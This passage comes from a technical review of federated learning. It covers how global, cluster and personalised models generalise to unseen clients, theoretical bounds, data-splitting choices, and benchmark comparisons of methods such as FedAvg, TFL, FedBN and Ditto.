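| Global model | Unseen client from either cluster | 0.082 |
| Cluster model | Unseen client from that cluster | 0.064 |
| Cluster model | Unseen client from the other cluster | 0.224 |

The cluster model is better than the global model for a newcomer that belongs to the cluster and much worse for one that doesn't, so a newcomer should use a cluster model only if it is fairly sure of its assignment. With these numbers, the global model is safer once the chance of a wrong assignment exceeds about 11%. A hospital from a third cluster that was absent from training would get an error of 0.162 from the global model and 0.224 from either cluster model.

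The same arithmetic shows when a model trained by one client alone works well for similar clients. With five measurements, a model that a hospital trains alone has an error of 0.24 on another hospital in its cluster, three times the global model's error. With 100 measurements, the hospital's model has the lower error there, 0.050 compared with 0.059 for the global model, but its error on the other cluster is 0.21. A client's model can therefore specialise to a group without any cooperation, provided that the client has enough data and the group's members are similar enough.

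### Bounds for unseen clients

Most models are too complicated for exact errors, and theorists settle for upper bounds. Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, also assume that clients come at random from one population, but allow any family of models of limited flexibility. They measure flexibility by the VC dimension $d$, roughly the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. They compare the model with the lowest training loss to the best single model for the entire population. If the loss never exceeds $b$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$ the difference between their population losses is at most

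$$c_1 b\sqrt{\frac{d}{Kn}} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2Kn}} + c_2 b\sqrt{\frac{d}{K}} + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2K}},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The terms with $Kn$ come from having finitely many examples, and those with only $K$ from having finitely many clients. More data per client cannot shrink the latter.

In the hospital example, the best single model is the population mean, and the global model's excess error on an unseen client is $s/(Kn) + t/K$. Hu and colleagues prove that the difference shrinks at this faster rate, with no square roots, if the Bernstein condition also holds. Roughly, this condition requires any model whose loss is close to the best to make nearly the same predictions as the best model. Squared loss with a convex family of models meets it.

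They conclude that unseen clients benefit on average from a model that others trained. As Hu and colleagues note, though, the bound only guarantees that the trained model isn't much worse than the best single model, which is itself poor when clients differ greatly. In the hospital example, this limit is the floor of 0.1.

Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, bound the two gaps by how much the trained model reveals about its training. They imagine $K$ pairs of clients, with a coin toss $V_i$ deciding which client of pair $i$ takes part. Each client in turn has $n$ pairs of examples, and further coin tosses $U$ decide which example of each pair it trains on. For a loss between 0 and 1, the sum of the gaps has expected size at most

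$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W; V \mid \tilde Z, U)}{K}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(W; U \mid \tilde Z, V)}{Kn}}.$$

Here $W$ stands for the model's weights and $\tilde Z$ for all the candidate examples. The conditional mutual information $I(W; V \mid \tilde Z, U)$ measures how much the weights reveal about the participants to someone who already knows $\tilde Z$ and $U$. If the weights reveal nothing about who took part, there is no participation gap. The participation term is also zero if all clients have the same distribution. Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about its training data, so it also limits the gaps.

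This bound has the same two parts as the hospital example. When the global average predicts individual measurements, its out-of-sample gap is $2s/(Kn)$, because each training measurement pulls the average slightly towards itself. Adding the participation gap of $2t/K$ gives $2t/K + 2s/(Kn)$. Wang, Long and Mao also recover the $1/K$ rate for a single round of FedAvg with a class of losses that includes squared loss. For smooth, strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped, with one lowest point) they get a faster rate, but only for the out-of-sample gap. The proof needs a model whose loss is already at its minimum on each client's data, which isn't guaranteed for clients that weren't in training.

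*A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) extends the coin-toss construction to any number of sampling levels, such as regions, hospitals within regions and patients within hospitals. Each level adds to the bound a term that measures how much knowing the coin tosses changes the distribution of trained models. The paper again bounds the participation gap and the out-of-sample gap in separate proofs.

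Wu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Advocating for the Silent*, do not assume that unseen clients come from the same population as participating ones. They argue that examples that are rare among participating clients may be common elsewhere, and they define a loss that gives rare examples more weight. Their bound on the difference between this loss and the training loss is smaller when clients with more varied data (higher entropy) have more influence on the average. In practice they weight each client by the exponential of its label entropy, so a client with ten equally common labels counts five times as much as one with two, however much data each has. Based on a related bound, they select clients whose updates differ most from the others'.

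The advice is sensible if unseen clients have broader data than participating ones, but the bound is weak support for it. The bound assumes that the clients' data sources are independent. With $M$ clients of equal entropy $H$ and equal weight, its entropy terms then add up to $b(M-1)H$, which grows as clients join, while the participation gap in the hospital example shrinks. Another term sums a loss over every possible example. The bound can help rank clients, but it cannot predict the loss on a new one. Ranking by variety also favours clients with mislabelled data, and Wu, Xu and colleagues suggest removing clients with extremely high entropy.

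### When to share, and with whom

For a participating client, the question is whether other clients' data will help more than they mislead. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, compare two bounds on a client's excess loss. With $d$ again measuring the flexibility of the model family, and all clients holding $n$ examples, they are, up to constants,

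$$\text{local: } \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \text{global: } \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{Kn}} + \mathrm{disc}(P_k, \bar P).$$

The discrepancy $\mathrm{disc}(P_k, \bar P)$ is the largest difference, over all models in the family, between a model's loss on client $k$'s distribution and its loss on the average distribution. It takes the place of $t$ in the hospital example. Unlike a general measure of distance, it ignores differences that don't matter to the task. If two people's photos have different backgrounds but every model in the family has the same loss on both sets, the discrepancy between them is zero.

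Mansour and colleagues then analyse three kinds of model that lie between local and global.

- Cluster models. With $q$ clusters, the noise part of the bound grows with $q$ while the discrepancy part shrinks. One cluster gives the global model and $K$ clusters give local training. The bound requires each cluster to hold more examples on average than $d$, whereas the number per client only has to exceed the logarithm of $q$. Clients join whichever cluster's model has the lowest loss on their data.
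- Mixed data. Each client trains on a weighted mixture of its own examples and a small sample of everybody's, and chooses the weight by validation. In its plain form this means sending clients other people's data, so the paper also proposes more private variants.
- Mixed models. Each client averages the predictions of a local and a shared model, as in the hospital blend. The bound requires the average client to have many more examples than the local model's own $d$, which favours small local models.

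The mixed-data method was introduced partly because its developers knew of no theoretical guarantee for ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains a model on everyone's data first and the client's data last, so the examples don't arrive in the random order that the standard proofs require.

Comparing upper bounds does not prove that one method is better than another, since one bound may simply be looser. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, close this hole for smooth, strongly convex, bounded losses by also proving a lower bound, an error that no method can avoid on the hardest problems. They measure heterogeneity by $R^2$, the average squared distance between the clients' best weights and the mean of those weights. For $K$ clients of similar size, and up to constant factors,

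- FedAvg has an excess loss of at most $1/(Kn) + R^2$,
- local training has at most $1/n$, and
- every method has at least $1/(Kn) + \min(R^2, 1/n)$ on some problem.

So FedAvg matches the lower bound when $R^2$ is below about $1/n$, and local training matches it when $R^2$ is above that. At least one of the two is therefore always optimal in the worst case. The threshold corresponds to $n = s/t$ in the hospital example. A federation can use this result without knowing $R^2$ by training both models, comparing their test errors and keeping the better one.

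The theorem ignores constant factors, so it doesn't prove that client models are pointless. For example, it treats the hospital blend's error of 0.055 as equivalent to the 0.10 of each baseline. Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn against reading it as a claim that the two baselines suffice in practice. Their analysis of FedProx, which lets each client keep its own model but penalises distance from the global one, doesn't reach the lower bound at intermediate heterogeneity. They suspect that the gap comes from their proof rather than the method.

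Organisations may have a further option, which is to choose their partners. Sun, Kountouris and Zhang (2024), in *How to Collaborate*, bound the test error of client $i$ when it trains in a group $G$ that holds $D_G$ examples in total. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for a strongly convex loss,

$$\epsilon_i \le \frac{4L^2}{\delta \mu D_G} + d_1(P_G, P_i) + \lambda.$$

$L$ describes how steep the loss is, $\mu$ describes how curved it is, $d_1$ is a distance between the group's data and the client's own, and $\lambda$ reflects any difference in how the group and the client would label the same input. A good partner therefore has a lot of data and a distribution similar to the client's.

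They illustrate this with three clients and CIFAR-10 photos. Clients 1 and 2 hold 20% and 80% of the training images for the same five classes, and client 3 holds all the images for the other five. The table shows each client's test error in percent after ten epochs.

| Who trains together | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 38.2 | 25.1 | 15.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 15.9 |
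| 1 and 3 | 96.1 | 26.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 39.4 | 56.8 | 27.3 |
| All three | 49.9 | 49.4 | 31.3 |

Client 1 gains a great deal from training with client 2, which gains nothing measurable in return. This is consistent with the bound, whose data term falls by 80% for client 1 but only 20% for client 2. The mismatch term also ranks the harmful partnerships correctly, because each client's error rises with the share of the group's images that come from classes it doesn't have. That share is 83% for client 1 when it trains with client 3, and 17% for client 3, whose error barely changes. Companies may find it hard to sustain a partnership that helps only one of them, unless the larger one gets something else from it.

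Sun and colleagues use clients' model updates to estimate the distances and form groups during training. *Optimizing the Collaboration Structure in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides clients into coalitions by how much data they hold and how far apart their distributions are, to avoid a global model that is worse than local training.

### How much depends on the assumptions

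The results for unseen clients depend most on the assumption of random sampling. Yuan and colleagues consider it reasonable for phones, although the night-time bias in which phones train already violates it. Suppose the hospitals able to join a federation have true averages 0.3 higher, on average, than those that cannot join. The global model's error on an unseen hospital then rises by $0.3^2 = 0.09$, however many hospitals take part. With a thousand participating hospitals, the $2t/K$ formula gives a participation gap of 0.0002, but the real gap is 0.0902. Without random sampling, more clients still reduce the part of the gap due to chance, but the gap need not tend to zero.

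The comparison between local and shared training depends only on how much the participating clients differ from each other, so it doesn't require clients to be sampled at random. The $s/t$ threshold holds for ten particular hospitals if $t$ is replaced by the spread of their own averages. The bounds of Mansour and colleagues, of Chen, Zheng and colleagues, and of Sun and colleagues don't assume a population of clients either, but they do assume that a client's future data resemble its training data, which may fail if a hospital's patients change.

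The assumption of bounded loss matters less. The error rate is bounded, and although the loss used to train classifiers usually isn't, Hu and colleagues prove similar results for unbounded losses, with slower rates when extreme values are more common. The hospital calculation only needs finite variances. Strong convexity is a more serious restriction, because neural networks don't have it. The threshold between local and shared training is proved for problems such as logistic regression and applies to neural networks only by analogy. The proofs by Hu and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues also concern the model that minimises the training loss exactly. FedAvg may stop short of that minimum when clients' copies of the model diverge, which adds an error that the main formulas leave out.

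Even where the assumptions hold, most of the bounds are too loose to predict a gap. In the bound of Hu and colleagues, the last term alone is 0.12 for 100 clients with $b = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and it falls to 0.01 only with about 15,000 clients. The terms that contain $d$ are far larger. Mansour and colleagues put $d$ in the millions for keyboard models, while a typical user has hundreds of examples. With $d$ at one million and 100 examples per user, their local bound is at least 100, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

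The bounds of Wang, Long and Mao are the exception. They trained small image classifiers with FedAvg on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, giving each client two blocks of images sorted by label. To make the calculation manageable, they used versions of the bounds that depend on the model's losses rather than its weights. These bounds stayed below 1 and close to the measured gap. The version without square roots was tighter on MNIST, where training error was small, and the version with square roots was usually tighter on CIFAR-10. But they compared the bounds only with the sum of the two gaps, which doesn't show how accurate the participation part is. Estimating that part also requires the model's losses on clients left out of training, and anyone who has those losses can measure the participation gap directly.

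## Experiments that keep clients out of training

The most direct way to test whether a global model works for new clients is to leave some clients out of training and evaluate the model on them. Yuan and colleagues did this for six tasks with their three-way split. Other researchers have run harder tests, in which the held-out clients differ systematically from all the training clients.

### The participation gap on six tasks

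Two of the tasks use handwriting, divided by writer. EMNIST-10 has only digits, and EMNIST-62 has digits and letters. In another two, the model predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays, divided by role, and the next word in Stack Overflow posts, divided by user. The last two use photos from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Those photos have no owners, so Yuan and colleagues grouped them into artificial clients, 300 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, by a method described below.

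The handwriting model was a small network with about a million weights, trained for 3,000 rounds with 20 clients per round. The photo tasks used ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 2,000 rounds, and the text tasks used recurrent networks, which read a text one step at a time. The server used two variants of FedAvg, called FedAvgM and FedAdam, which take account of the changes made in earlier rounds as well as the new average. Plain FedAvg, which simply adopts each new average, was less accurate on these tasks but had similar gaps.

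The table gives percentage accuracy on fresh data from participating clients and on data from unseen clients. For the "pooled" columns, the researchers put all the participating clients' training data on one machine and trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | Federated, participating | Federated, unseen | Gap | Pooled, participating | Pooled, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 0.6 |
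| EMNIST-62 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 86.3 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 59.7 | 55.4 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 0.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 0.6 |

Every task has a participation gap, but in federated training it is below one percentage point on the four datasets with natural clients. The two largest participation gaps are on the photo tasks, and their size depends partly on how the researchers constructed the clients. The out-of-sample gap is often much larger. On CIFAR-100, the model scored 99.8% on its training photos and 57.2% on fresh photos from the same clients. Even a small participation gap can matter when errors are rare. On EMNIST-10, the error rate rose from 0.4% on participating writers to 1.1% on unseen ones.

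The gap also appears with pooled training, and is larger there in four of the six tasks, so federation can't be the main cause. The model has learned from some people's data and not from others', wherever the training takes place. Federated training did reduce accuracy on unseen clients, by up to 3.3 points compared with pooled training.

The average accuracy gap understates how much worse the model does on some unseen clients. In Yuan and colleagues' EMNIST-62 experiment, the 25th percentile of client accuracy was 82.1% for participating clients and 78.6% for unseen ones, a difference about four times the average gap. On EMNIST-10, the fifth percentile was 100% for participating clients and 91.7%, or one mistake in twelve digits, for unseen ones.

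The gap persisted when the team changed the learning rates, the number of passes each client made over its data in a round, and the depth of the network. A moderate penalty on large weights improved accuracy on unseen clients, but a strong one hurt participating and unseen clients alike. In both text tasks the gap grew as training went on, a sign that the model was overfitting to its participating clients. The researchers chose the learning rates that gave the highest sum of accuracy on participating clients' fresh data and on unseen clients. The unseen clients therefore had some influence on the training, which makes all the scores slightly optimistic.

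### More clients, or more data from each

Yuan and colleagues also trained on random subsets of the participating clients. Accuracy on unseen clients rose as the subsets grew, and the gap tended to shrink, much as the $2t/K$ formula predicts. Larger subsets also contain more data, so the researchers then fixed the total number of handwritten digits and varied how many writers supplied them, from 5% of the clients with 128 digits each to 80% of the clients with eight each. The model did better on unseen clients when the digits came from more writers.

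The hospital calculation predicts this too, since its error on an unseen client falls as $K$ grows with the total $Kn$ fixed. It also predicts that participating clients should do slightly worse, but in the experiment their accuracy rose as well. The likely reason is that the hospitals in the calculation need different answers, whereas a handwritten seven has the same correct label whoever wrote it. The experiment covers only digits, and its results may not carry over to tasks in which the same input has different right answers for different clients.

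### Why a label split hides the gap

To see whether artificial clients behave like real ones, Yuan and colleagues split the EMNIST digits among clients either by writer or by label, drawing each artificial client's mix of digits from a Dirichlet distribution. The artificial clients had more uneven mixes of digits than the real writers, but the model did practically as well on unseen artificial clients as on participating ones. Splitting CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by label also gave almost no gap. When EMNIST was split by writer, the model did clearly worse on unseen clients.

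A short calculation shows why. In a label split, each client's images of a given digit are a random draw from everybody's images of that digit. The model's error rate on fresh images of digit $y$, written $e_y$, is therefore the same for every client. If $q_{\text{seen}}(y)$ and $q_{\text{unseen}}(y)$ are the shares of digit $y$ among the images of participating and unseen clients, then

$$\text{participation gap} = \sum_y \big(q_{\text{unseen}}(y) - q_{\text{seen}}(y)\big)\, e_y .$$

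When images are split among clients by label, accuracy on training clients and unseen clients can differ only if the two groups have different overall label mixes. With dozens of clients in each group, the mixes are nearly the same. Suppose the error rates for individual labels range from 0.5% to 2.5%, and 5% of the unseen clients' images would have to change label for the mixes to match. The accuracy gap is then at most 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 percentage points. A split by writer can produce a larger gap because the model has trained on one group's handwriting and not the other's, so the error rates themselves differ.

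Yuan and colleagues' own explanation is that a modest number of label-split clients together represent the whole dataset. This requires each such client's images of a digit to vary more widely than a real writer's. To test this, the researchers trained a small generative model on each client's images of a single digit and used it to estimate their entropy, a measure of variety. The average estimate was 44 nats (units of entropy) for real writers and 48 for label-split clients, a difference that corresponds to a range of images about 55 times as wide. Their appendix gives 40 and 50 instead. Label-split clients have the higher entropy in both, but the estimates are based on only about ten images per client and digit, so the exact values aren't very reliable.

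### The semantic split

For datasets without natural clients, Yuan and colleagues propose a semantic split, which gives each client images that are alike in more than their label. They used this split to make the CIFAR clients.

1. A network already trained on other images turns each photo into a list of 1,280 numbers describing its content. A standard compression step, principal component analysis, reduces the list to 256.
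2. For each label separately, the algorithm sorts the photos into as many clusters as there will be clients, and describes each cluster by a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. With 100 clients there are 100 clusters of apples, 100 of bicycles and so on.
3. It picks two labels at random and measures how far each cluster of the first is from each cluster of the second, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. It then pairs the clusters one to one so that the total divergence is as small as possible.
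4. It pairs the second label's clusters with those of another random label, and continues until every label is in the chain. Each chain of linked clusters becomes one client.

Clustering the photos label by label gives every client all the labels and its photos a consistent look. Clustering all the photos at once would be simpler, but the clusters would largely reproduce the labels. Applied to handwritten digits, the method gave each artificial client's digits a recognisable style across all ten labels.

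On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the semantic split produced the gaps of 1.7 and 3.0 points in the table. Artificial clients can therefore have a participation gap, but nobody can say whether these gaps are the right size, because the photos have no real owners to compare with. The clusters are also rough. CIFAR-100 has 600 photos per class, so with 100 clients each cluster holds about six, which is very few for estimating a distribution in 256 dimensions. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023) write in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization* that the result depends heavily on the network used to represent the photos, though they consider the method good for datasets that don't record where their images came from.

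### Results that rest on label splits

Most federated learning experiments still use label splits of ordinary image collections, according to *Federated Dataset Simulation* (Siomos, Ngo and colleagues, 2026). Such experiments can show how uneven labels affect training, but they reveal very little about performance on new clients. If researchers hold out clients from a label split, almost any global model will have a gap near zero, unless the participating clients lack some class altogether. A small gap on such a test is therefore no evidence that a method generalises to unseen clients.

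The choice of split can also change which method looks best. Siomos and colleagues compared seven ways of training a global model on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photos, with ten clients. They used a label split and a "geometric" split, for which they represented each image with a pretrained network, sorted the images into ten clusters and gave each client one cluster. When training started from random weights, FedSAM, in which clients look for weights that can change a little without raising the loss, came last under the label split and first under the geometric split. With pretrained weights, SCAFFOLD, which corrects for clients drifting apart, beat FedSAM by 0.18 points under the label split but trailed it by 4.77 points under the geometric split.

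The scores are for the global model on common validation data, so whether the ranking would also change on unseen clients is an open question. The geometric split also doesn't represent real clients well. On handwriting, it made clients about eleven times as far apart in appearance as real writers are, by the researchers' own measure. Because it clusters all images at once, it also makes clients' label mixes uneven, a problem the semantic split avoids. On Tiny ImageNet with ten clients, its label mixes were more uneven than the label split's. Siomos and colleagues acknowledge that a harder benchmark isn't necessarily more realistic.

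### Withholding a whole domain

Researchers studying federated domain generalisation keep a whole domain out of training, such as every sketch or every hospital in a region. They often leave out each domain in turn and report the average result. One widely used dataset, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photos and sketches.

Ma, Li and Peng (2024), in *Beyond the Federation*, designed a training method for such tests, topology-aware federated learning (TFL). Plain averaging can neglect unusual clients, and training for the worst-off clients can give too much influence to outliers. TFL tries to balance the two. The server compares the clients' model weights and links clients whose models are similar, which suggests that their data are similar too. It then measures how central each client is in the resulting network, by how often the client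 lies on the shortest path between two others, and converts this into shares $p_k$ that add up to one. The model's weights $w$ solve

$$\min_{w} \max_{a} \; \sum_k a_k f_k(w) - q\, D(a \,\|\, p),$$

where $f_k$ is client $k$'s loss, $a_k$ is the weight it gets in training, and $D$ measures how far the weights $a$ are from the shares $p$. The maximum moves weight towards clients with high losses, and the penalty pulls it back towards central clients. If $q$ is zero, only the worst-off clients count. If $q$ is very large and all shares are equal, the method becomes plain averaging.

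Ma and colleagues tested it on PACS and on OfficeHome, a set of photos and drawings of everyday objects, with five clients per style. Their other tests left hospitals or states out of training.

| Clients left out | Score | FedAvg | TFL | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One style of PACS | Accuracy, % | 67.40 | 69.95 | 83.62 |
| One style of OfficeHome | Accuracy, % | 32.73 | 34.89 | 69.0 |
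| 14 hospitals in the western US | AUC, % | 57.18 | 58.41 | 67.04 |
| 5 institutions with brain scans | Overlap with the true tumour, % | 71.45 | 74.29 | 83.14 |
| 24 western US states | Temperature error (lower is better) | 0.626 | 0.498 | 0.400 |
| 24 southern US states | Temperature error (lower is better) | 2.017 | 1.743 | 1.449 |

For PACS and OfficeHome, the pooled figure is the better of two methods designed for new domains.

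In the hospital test, each client was one hospital from eICU, a US database of intensive-care records. After preparation, the data covered about 19,000 patients at 72 hospitals. The model used the drugs patients received in their first 48 hours in intensive care to predict which of them would die. It trained on the 58 hospitals in the Midwest, the Northeast and the South, and the 14 in the West were unseen. AUC is the chance that the model gives a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived, so guessing scores 50%. TFL scored 58.41%, 1.2 points more than FedAvg, and both scores are poor.

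The pooled model was tested on the same western hospitals and reached 67.04%, so their unfamiliarity can't explain FedAvg's shortfall of nearly ten points. Something about federated training on this dataset lowers performance by far more than TFL recovers. The reported AUCs are also each method's best over 30 rounds, reached in round 2 for TFL and round 6 for FedAvg. If Ma and colleagues picked those rounds by the scores on the western hospitals, as seems likely, a new hospital should expect a somewhat lower AUC.

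In the temperature test, the unseen clients differ systematically from the training clients. Each client is a US state, and the model predicts the next six months' temperatures from the previous six. When FedAvg trained on the northern states, its error was 0.155 on new data from those states and 2.017 on the southern ones, 13 times as high. Pooled training had the same problem, with errors of 0.133 and 1.449. Training on more northern states would hardly have helped, because the southern data are outside the range of the training data.

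### Special methods against plain averaging

Ma and colleagues report that TFL beat FedAvg in every test, by 1.2 to 2.8 points in those scored as percentages. Bai and colleagues compared 14 methods on seven datasets, mostly with 100 clients, and reached a less encouraging conclusion. Some of the methods came from ordinary domain generalisation, some from work on differences between clients, and four were designed for domain generalisation in federated learning.

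A setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls how much clients differ. A share $\lambda$ of each domain is spread evenly over all clients, and the rest goes to the clients assigned to that domain. With two domains of 1,000 images, 100 clients and $\lambda = 0.1$, each client gets 19 images from its own domain and one from the other. Some domains are used only to choose between versions of a model, and the test domains are not used for training or for that choice. The table gives results on a scale from 0 to 1 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

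| Dataset | Plain training, pooled data | Plain averaging | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Camelyon17 (medical images) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| IWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Py150 (program code) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.61 |

On the first four datasets, which test on new domains, no method clearly beat plain averaging, even though the last column shows the best of a dozen attempts. The results are very different for CelebA and CivilComments, where the test groups do occur in training and the aim is to do well on the group the model serves worst. Plain averaging can neglect a small group because doing so barely raises the average loss. The best method on CelebA, agnostic federated learning, instead trains for the least favourable weighting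 of the clients. The best on CivilComments pushes the model to represent different domains in similar ways. In the federated setting, several methods beat plain averaging on CelebA by wide margins, although Bai and colleagues write that only FedDG did.

Methods that protect minority clients can help new clients a great deal if the new clients resemble a neglected minority of the participating ones. The evidence for special methods is much weaker when new clients come from an entirely new setting.

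The seventh dataset, handwriting divided by writer, was too easy. Adding examples from the test writers to the training data made no measurable difference, which fits the gap of less than one point that Yuan and colleagues found. Bai and colleagues recommend testing on datasets where such examples do help.

They also found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of clients grew, in the worst case from 90% with one client to 10% with 200. Yuan and colleagues found that more clients help, but in the handwriting experiments each extra client was another writer with their own style. Here, extra clients only split the same data from a few domains into smaller parts, which made training harder without adding variety.

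Claims about special methods also depend on how well the baseline was run. On PACS, FedAvg scored 67.40% for Ma and colleagues and 96% for Bai and colleagues, whose set-ups differ in many ways. FedSR, which simplifies the model's internal representation of its inputs, was 0.8 points better than FedAvg in the first study and 41 points worse in the second when each client held a single domain. Given differences this large, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a method is better unless the same team ran both methods with equal care.

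In *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion* (Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues, 2025), the server uses the last layer of each client's model to work out artificial internal representations of that client's data. The clients use these to learn representations that look the same across domains, and the averaging step favours the weights that matter most to each client's predictions. With one style of PACS left out of training, the method scored 88.21%, against 82.30% listed for FedAvg, an apparent gain of 5.9 points. But when the researchers ran their own code without the two new parts, leaving something close to plain averaging, it scored 86.81%. The new parts therefore added 1.4 points on PACS, and they added 0.7 on OfficeHome. The researchers also reran a competing method, gPerXAN, with its developers' code and got 80.72% on PACS, compared with the 87.94% its developers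 had reported.

Newer work studies different conditions, which makes comparison with plain averaging harder. *FedUDG* (Ren, Gan and Yu, 2026) considers federations in which most participating clients have no labels. The labelled clients alone maintain a reference point for each class, and an unlabelled client trains on a predicted class for an image only if the reference points and the model's ordinary classifier confidently agree on it. The method had the highest average accuracy on unseen clients in 12 of 13 settings. Ren and colleagues say nobody had studied this combination of problems before, so the competing methods were built for other purposes. Part of the lead over any method that uses only labelled clients also comes from the extra data.

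The controlled comparisons suggest that methods aimed at unseen clients gain about one to three points over plain averaging on new domains, and sometimes nothing. Ma and colleagues' models trained on pooled data beat their federated ones by much more than that on the same unseen clients, so better federated training in general may help unseen clients more than these methods do.

### Held-out clients and real newcomers

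A client held out of a public dataset went through the same collection process as the training clients. The EMNIST writers all filled in forms for the same US agency, and the Stack Overflow users all wrote on the same forum. The eICU hospitals all contributed to one database, and Ma and colleagues converted their records into the same 1,411 columns, one per drug. A hospital that joins a real federation may name drugs differently or record them at other times, and a model could fail on its data in ways that tests on held-out hospitals would miss. The gaps in these experiments are therefore probably smaller than those that many real newcomers would face.

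Withholding a domain can overstate how much new clients differ from those in training, since few real clients differ from the rest as much as sketches differ from photos. It also yields few test cases. PACS has only four styles, so its average rests on four results, and in Ma and colleagues' test FedAvg's accuracy ranged from 55.83% on art paintings to 77.87% on photos.

Some domains held out of federated training aren't really new to the model. Palakkadavath and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photos. Their method scored 97.92% when photos were the unseen domain and 81.62% when sketches were.

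## Experiments on models fitted to single clients

The held-out clients in those experiments used the global model without adapting it. A client with some data of its own can often do better by adapting the model. The many methods proposed for this differ in when the adaptation happens, what the client keeps local, and what a new client needs before it can get its own model.

### Five ways to make a client model

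Fine-tuning trains a copy of the finished global model further on the client's own examples. It requires choosing the learning rate (the size of the training steps), the number of passes over the examples, and which layers may change. With no passes, the client keeps the global model, and the longer it trains, the more the result depends on its own data.

FedBN keeps part of the model private during the federated training itself. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. For a signal $x$, such a layer computes

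$$\gamma\,\frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v}} + \beta,$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the signal's mean and variance, and training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In FedBN the server averages everything except these layers, and each client keeps its own. If one hospital's scanner makes brighter images than another's, each hospital can cancel its own brightness before the signals reach the shared layers.

Ditto gives every client two complete models. In each round a client does the following.

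1. It trains the global model $w$ on its data and returns it to the server, as in FedAvg.
2. It also trains a private model $u_k$ to minimise $F_k(u_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert u_k - w\rVert^2$, where $F_k$ is the loss on its own data. The second term pulls the private model towards the global one.
3. It keeps $u_k$ for its own predictions and for the next round.

With $\lambda = 0$ the private model comes from local training alone, and with a very large $\lambda$ it is almost the global model. In the hospital example, if the loss is half the squared error and hospital $k$'s own average is $\bar x_k$, the private model is $(\bar x_k + \lambda w)/(1+\lambda)$, the same blend of own and global averages as before. The best blend has $\lambda = s/(nt)$, which is 2 with five measurements per hospital and 0.5 with twenty, so clients with more data need less pull towards the global model.

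Nearest-neighbour mixing (kNN-Per) leaves the global model's weights alone. The client runs each of its labelled examples through the global model and stores the internal representation that comes out, together with the label. For a new input, it finds the stored representations closest to the new one, ten of them in the experiments below, and turns their labels into a prediction. It then mixes this with the global model's prediction:

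$$p(y \mid x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{neighbours}}(y \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{global}}(y \mid x).$$

The last approach uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. The server keeps one hypernetwork and, for each client, a short list of numbers (a vector) that represents that client.

1. The server feeds the client's vector into the hypernetwork, which produces a full set of weights for that client.
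2. The client trains these weights on its own data and sends back the change.
3. The server works backwards from the change and adjusts both the hypernetwork and the vector, so that the next set of weights will be closer to the trained one.

The server never averages client models here. Clients learn from one another because they all help to train the same hypernetwork.

| Method | What belongs to one client | What a newcomer needs |
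|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A full copy of the model | Labelled examples |
| FedBN | The normalisation layers | Values for those layers |
| Ditto | A full private model | A private model, or a rule for making one |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing | A store of its examples | Labelled examples |
| Hypernetwork | A vector | A vector, fitted or computed from its data |

Clients must also store Ditto's private model between rounds. Wu and colleagues therefore consider such methods better suited to organisations than to phones, most of which train once or never.

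### Why some methods collapse on unseen clients

In pFL-Bench, Chen and colleagues compared 24 federated methods and combinations of methods under the same conditions. For each dataset, they randomly excluded 20% of the clients from training. They tuned every method's settings on validation data and averaged the results of three runs. The handwriting dataset, FEMNIST, had 200 writers with about 217 images each, so 160 writers participated and 40 were unseen. A fifth of the participating writers trained in each round. The table gives percentage accuracy, weighted towards larger clients.

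| Method | Participating writers | Unseen writers |
|---|---|---|
| Local training | 68.74 | – |
| FedAvg | 83.97 | 81.97 |
| FedAvg, then fine-tuning | 86.44 | 84.94 |
| FedBN | 86.72 | 7.86 |
| FedBN, then fine-tuning | 88.51 | 82.87 |
| Ditto | 88.39 | 2.20 |
| Ditto, then fine-tuning | 85.72 | 56.96 |

Fine-tuning FedAvg's model added 2.5 points for participating writers and 3.0 for unseen ones, so on this task adaptation helped unseen clients at least as much as participating ones.

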